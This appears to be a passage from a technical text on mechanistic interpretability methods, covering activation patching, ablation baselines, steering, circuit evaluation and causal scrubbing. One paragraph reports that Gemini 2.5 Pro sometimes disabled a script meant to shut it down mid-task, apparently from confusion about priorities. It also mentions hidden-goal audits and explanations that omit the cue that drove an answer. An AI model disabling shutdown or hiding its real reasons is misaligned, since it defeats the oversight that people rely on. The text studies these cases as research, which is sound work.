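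Methods for comparing two models need a similar baseline. Researchers may compare activations from before and after fine-tuning and describe what changed. A simpler method is to send both models the same prompts and have a person or a third model list the differences in their responses. Researchers can use either list to predict how the models will differ on held-out prompts. The activation method is worth the extra work if its list predicts differences that the other list misses. This is most likely when ordinary prompts rarely reveal the change, as with a behaviour that only an unusual phrase triggers.

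### When the simple method lacks something it needs

The more convincing successes for SAEs come from tasks where the usual baseline has little data. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which, with few labelled examples, removing SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider this a narrow case because regular expressions are an easy concept for an SAE to capture.

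Marks defends a more general version of the idea. Suppose a classifier is trained to identify people's professions from short biographies, and profession and gender always go together in the training data, as they did for Lee and colleagues' doctors. A probe trained on this data can't learn gender separately from profession. SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues developed, doesn't need labels that separate the two. A person looks through the SAE features the classifier relies on and removes those that concern gender.

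Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that this shows the task is easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident about SHIFT on harder problems. He maintains that few other methods could work when no data separates the two properties and no simple list of words reveals one of them. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases are common, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead. The answer may differ between tasks, and testing it on any one of them would require giving a data-collection team the same time and budget as the interpretability team.

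### Starting with the simplest method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned these experiences into a general policy in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it no longer aims mainly for complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now recommends choosing an important problem and then a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that tracks progress on that problem. It advises researchers to try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning first, and to develop more complex methods only if those fail.

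The team cites its own SAE work as a warning. It spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't tell how much any improvement mattered. It learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. It also cites Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, where a direction from a single pair of prompts worked best and SAEs did not improve on it.

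An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt can be enough to explain its behaviour. While working through maths problems in a computer terminal, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The researchers tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

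Written reasoning might not reflect the real cause of a behaviour, so the explanation needs the evidence from changing the prompt as well as a plausible reading of the model's words. That evidence doesn't exclude every other explanation, since a model with some tendency to avoid shutdown might also comply with a firmer instruction. But any method that examines the model's internals would have to rule out the same explanation, and would take far more compute to run on a model of that size.

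Critics of this approach worry that success on a proxy task can stop reflecting progress on the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that learns to catch statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail on a model that lies strategically. The team's answer is to keep asking how someone could succeed at the proxy without making progress on the real problem, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops being useful. This helps only with failures that researchers can think of and find data for. The gap between proxy and goal is hardest to check for future models, which the team most wants to prepare for.

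Others argue that understanding is valuable in ways no benchmark measures, and that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, without an application in mind. The team replies that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. For example, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests, and anyone can check whether it does. This is close to how Sharkey and colleagues define understanding.

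That reply works for a finished explanation but is less convincing for research that has not yet produced a prediction. The team concedes that some researchers should pursue basic questions, though its members disagree about how many. It argues only that too few people in the field currently take the other approach. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the result. Two weeks suits quick experiments on existing models much better than work on a new kind of network.

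Researchers agree more about using SAEs for discovery. All the comparisons above began with a known concept, which favours supervised methods because labelled examples specify exactly what to find. SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought to label. Google DeepMind considers them powerful for this purpose, and cites features that represent whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. In the discussion with Marks, however, one researcher questioned whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than simpler methods, some of which need no access to a model's internals.

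The evidence so far can't settle that, partly because researchers ran the baselines with hindsight. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to discover that ChatGPT's texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human texts often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and showed that it was most active on punctuation. The probe could have led to the same discovery, but the researchers already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks in their own data with only linear probes.

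A fair comparison of discovery methods would give separate teams the same model, time and budget, withhold what there was to find, and count the findings that held up on new data. Audits of models with a deliberately hidden goal come close to this design. Marks acknowledges that in one such audit, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline for the SAEs.

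## Interventions inside the model

Probes and SAEs can pick out directions that the model never uses. To test whether a direction is used, researchers change activations while the model runs and measure the effect on its output.

### Removing, copying and adding

An ablation compares two runs on the same prompt. The researcher records the output of the unmodified model, then overwrites one component's output with a reference value, such as zero, and lets the later layers run on that value. Huang's study showed how easy it is to overwrite the wrong place. The difference between the two runs' outputs shows how much the model depends on the component for that prompt, but not what the component supplies. For example, a head that signals to later layers that the text is in English could look important for almost any question in English.

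Activation patching asks a narrower question by taking the new value from a run on a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps for finding where a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
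3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is. A component that deals only with the language should produce nearly the same activation for both, so copying that activation from one prompt to the other changes little. A different second prompt would test something else. For example, "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark but changes the language, while comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. A patching result therefore always concerns the difference between two particular prompts or sets of prompts.

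For steering, the researcher needs a direction v, such as the average activation on polite text minus the average on rude text. She adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at some layer, usually at every token:

h → h + αv

If steering along v makes the model more polite, this shows only that the direction can have that effect, because the strength α may push the activation much further along v than any ordinary prompt does.

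### Four tests and their controls

Researchers call a prompt clean if it produces the behaviour under study, and corrupted if it has been changed so that it no longer does. They can run four tests with these two kinds of prompt.

| Test | Intervention | What a positive result shows | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove or corrupt the part in a clean run | The behaviour suffers without the part | Do the same to a part of the same kind, in the same layer, with similar general importance |
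| Sufficiency | Copy the part's clean activation into a corrupted run | Restoring this activation is enough to bring the behaviour back | Copy the clean activation of an unrelated part of the same size |
| Interchange | Copy in the part's activation from an input where the variable has another value | The output moves to the answer that the other value implies | Copy from an input that differs as much but has the original value |
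| Specificity | Repeat any of these and measure other behaviours too | The target behaviour changes more than the others | Measure the same behaviours after changing a matched part |

An interchange test checks a more precise prediction than a necessity test does, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Rome", but few would make it answer "Paris".

A component can pass a test of necessity and fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B. Suppose C works only if both A and B do. In a corrupted run, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so A fails the sufficiency test. In a clean run, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both pass the necessity test. If C needs only one of them, the results are reversed, because restoring either is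 enough and corrupting only one does no harm. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism. Names for the two directions vary. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls copying from clean to corrupted "causal tracing" and the reverse "resample ablation".

It is also easy to read too much into a positive sufficiency result. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because the clean activation already reflects what the head copied. The activation is sufficient, but the neuron needs the head's output to produce it. Path patching, which passes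 a changed activation to only one later component, can show which components feed into which.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining the tests. Evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect also appears on held-out examples. The next section covers the further problems of scoring a whole circuit.

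### Calculating a patching score

Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers often put them on a common scale, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do:

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch left the corrupted result unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean one. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring each run by its logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.

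Suppose the Louvre prompt is clean and the Colosseum prompt is corrupted, with these invented figures:

| Run | "Paris" logit | "Rome" logit | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head A patched | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted, with a control head patched | 10 | 13.2 | −3.2 | 0.10 |

Head A scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The control head, which has nothing to do with landmarks, still scores (−3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.10, because patching it lowered the "Rome" logit without raising the "Paris" logit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, and any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will weaken that preference. Here, a patch that removed all preference between the two cities would score (0 + 4) / 8 = 0.5 without recovering anything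 about the Louvre. Head A scores 0.65 more than the control, and the separate logits confirm that patching it raised "Paris" as well as lowering "Rome".

Scores can also be negative, because some components make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda show that researchers can miss these components if they measure probability instead of logit difference. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", although two of its heads make that answer less likely. After one kind of corruption, the average probability of the right name was 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. To count as detected, a head's effect had to be at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant lowering the probability by about 0.027. One of the two heads fell short of this threshold, but Zhang and Nanda detected both when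 they measured logit difference.

### Zero, an average or another input

If an ablation replaces a component's output a with a reference value r, and the answer's score changes by w for each unit of output, then

effect = w × (a − r)

Suppose that w is 2 and that the component outputs 5.1 on the prompt under study, 5.0 on average and 4.7 on a second prompt. Replacing its output with zero lowers the answer's score by 10.2 points, compared with 0.2 for the average and 0.8 for the value from the second prompt. Each replacement measures a different effect, so none of these numbers is the component's true importance. Zero measures the effect of the whole output, including the part that never changes. The average measures the effect of the output's difference from its average, and the second prompt's value measures the effect of the difference between the two prompts.

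Later layers may come to rely on the constant part of about 5, so zeroing it could disrupt behaviours unrelated to the information the component carries. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. They consider the average slightly better, but in most situations they prefer a value from another prompt. In support of this choice, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations it could actually produce.

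Researchers who use a corrupted run must also decide how to corrupt the prompt. An influential study of factual recall added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and concluded that the model retrieves facts in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise with substituting a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hard to see with substitution. The noise peaks were two to five times as high as those with substitution.

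These peaks came from patching several neighbouring layers together. At its peak, the combined effect was typically at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately, so a peak at layer 16 is evidence about a group of layers more than about layer 16 itself.

The results also depend on which words are corrupted. In the task with John and Mary, when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method found all three.

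### Activations the model never produces

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways that have little to do with the missing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept this pattern but switched to the other name, as they should. With noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

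They then restored a group of earlier heads that determine where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole effect after word replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had evidently damaged something else that the name movers depend on. Noise also made a head that helps with the task appear to harm it.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are false or generally exaggerated. On some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. They tested models with at most 6 billion weights. They recommend using word replacement where possible, and noise when no suitable replacement exists.

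Replacing words keeps each prompt natural, but the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. A component that matters can then get a low score because of this mismatch.

### Black images and other blanks

Explanations of image classifiers have the same problem with pixels. In deletion, a common test of a saliency map, the tester replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. The replacement might be black, an average colour, noise or a blurred version of the surrounding area.

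*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 mapping methods on over 2,000 images with a standard classifier. It found that the ranking of the methods depended on which replacement was used, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could often find a replacement that favoured it.

They also proved that the best method can depend on how the pixels are altered, even for a linear model, which just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.2 and weights 1 and 3. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.9, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.6, so the first matters more. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels of the same model, the output changes on average by 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters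 more. Setting pixels to zero therefore favors methods that multiply each weight by the pixel's value, while adding this kind of noise favors methods that use the weight alone.

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information while keeping the image close to the model's training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both well. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from that data.

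Insertion, the reverse of deletion, starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings of the methods were much more stable than deletion's. But 80 per cent of its score came from images very unlike the training data, so the stability may only reflect how quickly each method makes the image resemble that data.

A model can report objects in a blank image. Picard and colleagues found that, for most replacements, their classifier confidently assigned an object class to an image made entirely of that replacement. Cui and Fan (2026) similarly report in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that an object detector still draws boxes and gives class scores when the input is completely black.

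The two groups respond differently. Picard and colleagues design a new blank for each model by searching for an image that leaves the model's second-to-last layer at zero. Cui and Fan keep the black image and treat the detector's output on it as the starting point. They build on integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from the blank image x′ to the real image x:

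credit for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average sensitivity to pixel i along the path

The credits add up to the output on the real image minus the output on the blank one. If a detector scores "dog" at 0.9 on a photograph and 0.2 on a blank image, the credits add up to 0.7.

Cui and Fan argue that black is the natural choice because people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which start from zero. This makes the comparison clear but not neutral, because by the formula above, a pixel that is already black gets no credit (xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero). The map therefore can't credit a black cat's fur, however much the detector relies on it. It explains why the model responds differently to this picture than to a black one, and should be reported that way.

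### Later layers that compensate

Removing an important part sometimes does little damage because another part takes over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion weights and factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. For the direct effect, they calculated how much the layer's addition to the stream, by itself, raises the logit of the model's top answer. For the ablation effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

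McGrath and colleagues found that the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers. It should be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Later MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less.

Heimersheim and Nanda report from this study that the backup makes up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, if a researcher removes a head that adds 2 points to the right answer's logit, the backup restores 1.4 points and the measured loss is only 0.6. The researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the head plays only a minor role. Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing the head should still have a measurable effect, but a strict threshold might exclude the head. Measuring the head's direct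 effect as well, or removing the head and its backup together, would reveal the discrepancy.

McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so teaches it to cope when parts are missing. The model's ability to cope must therefore have another cause.

Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. The pattern appears during training, but it is absent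 from GPT-2, the model used in many of the best-known patching studies.

In a further experiment, changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer corrected it. Patrawala and colleagues think this helps explain why steering often needs an extreme strength, since the next layer may partly undo the steering. If so, a failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a direction doesn't matter. A successful one at high strength shows what happens when the steering overwhelms the correction.

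### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch only one direction within an activation, because they think that this direction carries a particular concept. They leave everything else in the activation alone:

patched h = h + [(h from other prompt − h) · v] v

The bracketed term measures how much the two activations differ along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can make the model behave as if the concept had changed, even when the model doesn't normally use this direction for the concept.

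An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the correct name is John and −1 when it is Mary, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary prompts, although a value of 1 would make later layers produce "John". A researcher copies the activation's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a John prompt into a Mary prompt. The John activation is (1, 0) and the Mary activation is (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along v is (1, 1), and adding it to the Mary activation gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model outputs "John".

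The patch produces the result expected from a successful interchange test by combining information that normally has no effect on the output with a pathway that the model never uses. Copying the whole activation would give (1, 0), and the model would still output "Mary". A patch along one direction is therefore suspect if it has more effect than a patch of the whole activation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

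The two sides partly agree. Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that patching directions is useless, and they explore what further evidence would make it trustworthy. Their critics credit the examples with advancing the field. The reply makes it harder to reject a direction just because later layers don't read part of it, since that is true of many directions that work as intended. In the invented example, the problem is that the part later layers read never varies with the name on ordinary prompts. A researcher can check for this without deciding what counts as an illusion.

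### Locating a fact and editing it

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the place where patching showed a model recalling a fact did not predict where to edit it.

Many earlier studies had checked a location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changed. This is a reasonable first check, but the paper points out that edits might work equally well in other layers, and might not work better where the patching effect is stronger. The missing control is to make the same edit in many layers and compare its success in each layer with that layer's patching score.

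The result makes sense because patching finds activations that carry the fact in the unedited model, whereas an edit only has to make the model give the new answer. The edit may be able to do that from a layer that had little to do with the old answer. Conversely, in Agarwal and colleagues' work on Phi-4, knowing the depth at which the model settles on a sign did not let them change the sign. A claim about where to edit therefore needs its own experiment, though neither result means that patching found the wrong place.

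### Does an explanation use the real reason?

When a model explains its answer, it may draw on what led to the answer, or it may make up a plausible reason afterwards. In *What Would Falsify It?*, a September 2026 preprint, Eftekharizadeh used interventions to look for evidence of the first possibility. The preprint is mainly useful for its controls.

Each multiple-choice question began with a cue claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B mentioned the cue in fewer than 2 per cent of their explanations, and Qwen3-8B in 6.4 per cent. The cue clearly influenced the answers, but its absence from an explanation doesn't show whether the model used it when composing that explanation.

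Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents which option the cue names, and intervened on it in two ways. The necessity test erased the activation's component along that direction. The interchange test replaced the component with its value under a cue naming another option. The score was the resulting shift in next-token probabilities where the explanation begins, divided by the shift from actually changing the cue.

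Each effect had two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure after shuffling the labels that said which option each cue named. Before opening the test data, Eftekharizadeh fixed three conditions for a pass:

- The 95 per cent interval for the cue direction's effect must exclude zero.
- The control's effect must be less than half as large, even at the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for that ratio.
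- The interval for the control's effect must lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

The study used 202 questions to build the method, 298 to check it and 1,616 for the final test, which Eftekharizadeh analysed once. The intervention was applied at the layer where the cue was easiest to read on the first 202 questions, so the choice could not favour layers where the intervention happened to work.

The most instructive result came from Llama-3.2-3B. The fitted direction predicted the differences between cues almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Erasing it had an effect of 0.0028, which was larger than the effect of erasing the random direction in all three repetitions. The result would have looked successful with the random direction as the only control, but it failed because the direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

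The random direction tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect, and the shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce it without information about which option the cue named. Even 0.0028 is only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself. If the shuffled direction accounts for 70 per cent of that, what remains is less than 0.1 per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

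The other two main models failed for different reasons. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect. Qwen3-8B had an interchange effect statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was only about 0.01% of the natural effect.

Eftekharizadeh also checked how large each edit really was. Researchers usually scale directions to the same length, but this does not equalise the effect of erasing them:

size of the edit = |h · v|

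If an activation extends 6 units along one direction and 2 along another, erasing the first direction changes the activation three times as much as erasing the second. Steering avoids this problem because it adds the same amount along each direction. In the necessity test on Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit with shuffled labels was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue edit, so a larger control edit can't explain the failure.

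The audit mattered most for the one result that passed. Llama-3.2-1B, a fourth model that Eftekharizadeh added later under the same rules, met all three conditions on the interchange test. But the cue edits were about three times as large as the edits with shuffled labels and about twelve times as large as the random ones, so they may have had a bigger effect simply because they were larger. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the imbalance, without changing the rules to remove either. On the necessity test, the same model showed a promising effect of 0.0018 in the checking set, but this fell to −0.0006 in the final test, and the interval included zero.

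A separate experiment shows why an interchange test needs a control input. Copying the activations of whole components from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the model's output by 0.194. Copying them from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the cue in that run.

These failures don't show that explanations ignore the cue. The cue stays in the prompt while the model writes its explanation, and the direction-based tests edited only one position, so the model could still read the cue elsewhere, which might be why the effects were so small. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion, so even fully successful tests could not have separated the effect of the option's identity from the effect of that agreement. The shuffled control is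 also imperfect because it changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence does not establish use of the cue through the pathways tested.

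## Checking a full account of a mechanism

Intervening on one head or direction can show that it matters to the network. A full account of a mechanism is the stronger claim that certain parts, connected in a certain way, carry out a particular algorithm. Such an account can fail even if every part in it matters, because it may leave out a part that does the same job or misdescribe what the parts compute.

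### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give one of the most detailed accounts of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Zhang and Nanda later used the same task to compare ways of corrupting a prompt. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and it is higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

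The proposed algorithm is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assign these steps to different heads:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Induction heads supply the same signal by another route, using information from previous token heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this signal and steer the next group of heads away from "John" (S stands for the subject).
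3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, and then tested whether each group performed the function it was named for. For example, they simulated the output of a name mover attending only to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

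Two further groups of heads complicated the account. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found the other group, backup name movers, when they removed all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over the copying. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including eight backup name movers.

If the model follows this algorithm and discards repeated names, it should also struggle when the right answer is repeated, for example when the text mentions that Mary had a good day before John gives her something. In such passages, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The figure was 0.4 per cent in control sentences with an extra "John" instead, so the added length doesn't explain the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on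 repetition, but weaker evidence for the role of the particular heads since, as Wang and colleagues accept, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed any information about repetition from those outputs. They left the MLPs intact, so their account covers only attention heads, even though the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

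Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit can have no gap at all and still be only half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with just one of them performs perfectly. Completeness catches the omission by removing the same set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the model:

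incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the pathway in the circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model can still use its other pathway. A complete circuit should have a small score for every possible K. There are too many sets to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. The circuit failed the third, harder test, in which they built up K one part at a time to make the score as large as possible. They found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

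Minimality asks whether the circuit contains anything it doesn't need. Removing one part, v, may do little because a backup compensates, so the researcher first removes some other set K and then measures the effect of removing v as well:

minimality score of v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Every part had a score of at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. This test is lenient, because 1 per cent is a low threshold and the researchers could choose a different K for each part.

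Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete account. Removing random sets or whole groups showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

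### Swapping whatever should be interchangeable

These criteria concern which parts belong in the circuit, but they don't directly test what each part computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* aims to do that. The method uses the fact that a hypothesis about what a part computes also implies which of its activations are interchangeable.

Redwood illustrates this with a network that reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), copying A's activation from one run into the other should not hurt the network's performance, because both first numbers exceed 3. D's activation can also be copied, because each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two positions. B's cannot, because the second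 number exceeds 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input, because under the hypothesis part C doesn't matter.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Pick a reference input and note its correct answer.
2. For each part that feeds the output and is supposed to matter, pick a random input on which the part's hypothesised variable has the same value as on the reference input.
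3. For the parts that are supposed not to matter, pick any input at random.
4. Work back through the network in the same way, choosing new inputs for whatever feeds each important part.
5. Run the network on this mixture of activations and measure its loss against the reference answer.

After many repetitions, the average loss should be close to the original if the hypothesis is right.

Wang and colleagues made a similar swap by hand. They believed that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, not the name itself. Copying these heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions hardly changed the logit difference. When the copied outputs carried a different position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

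The usual score is the share of loss recovered, calculated as for SAEs but with a randomised loss in place of the loss with ablation:

share recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − original loss)

The randomised loss is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is scored against another input's correct answer. In an invented example where the original loss is 0.2, the randomised loss is 4.2 and the scrubbed loss is 1.0, the hypothesis recovers (4.2 − 1.0)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 80 per cent, of the loss.

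### Eighty-eight per cent of what?

The denominator can make a weak result look strong. Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether strings of brackets are balanced. The model is nearly always right and very confident, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs makes it confidently wrong about many strings, which raises the loss to 4.30. A baseline that ignores the input and always gives a 26 per cent chance of "balanced", the true share of balanced strings, has a loss of only 0.573.

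The table rescores three of the hypotheses with this constant guess in place of the randomised loss.

| Hypothesis about the bracket model | Scrubbed loss | Share recovered, shuffled baseline | Share recovered, constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks the nesting | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
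| The most detailed version, which also covers how the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

A hypothesis that seems to explain 88 per cent of the model's performance is barely better than a guess made without looking at the brackets. The most detailed hypothesis is much worse than that guess.

*Causal scrubbing* acknowledges in its appendix that the randomised loss is higher than the loss of an uninformed but calibrated guess. It defends the choice because the aim is to explain the model's own guesses, and a hypothesis that doesn't connect the inputs to the outputs would get exactly this loss. This defence has some merit. A scrubbed model can carry a lot of information and still have a higher loss than a constant guess, because it remains as confident as the original and each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The order of the three hypotheses is also the same in both columns,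 as it would be with any baseline above the original loss. The score is therefore usable for comparing hypotheses about one model on one dataset, as the appendix recommends, but "88 per cent explained" is misleading.

A drop in the score may only mean that the hypothesis is more specific. The vague hypothesis that the output depends somehow on the input permits no harmful swaps, so it recovers 100 per cent. A wrong hypothesis can also score well if its variable usually agrees with the right one. In the table's first row, a reader can't tell from the 88 per cent that a check is missing. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that comparing average losses lets errors cancel if the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others. Another comment there suggests a harsher test, looking for the worst swap that the hypothesis allows. *Interpretability Science* asks how anyone can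 interpret one such score without knowing what range to expect. Scoring many deliberately wrong hypotheses of the same size would give that range.

### Running the same swap on an algorithm

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis's prediction that nothing will change, while causal abstraction also tests predictions of change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

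Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y, stores S in a certain activation, and then adds z. To test it, a researcher chooses a base input and a source input and makes the same interchange twice:

- In the algorithm, she takes S from the source and everything else from the base. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), S becomes 9 and the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
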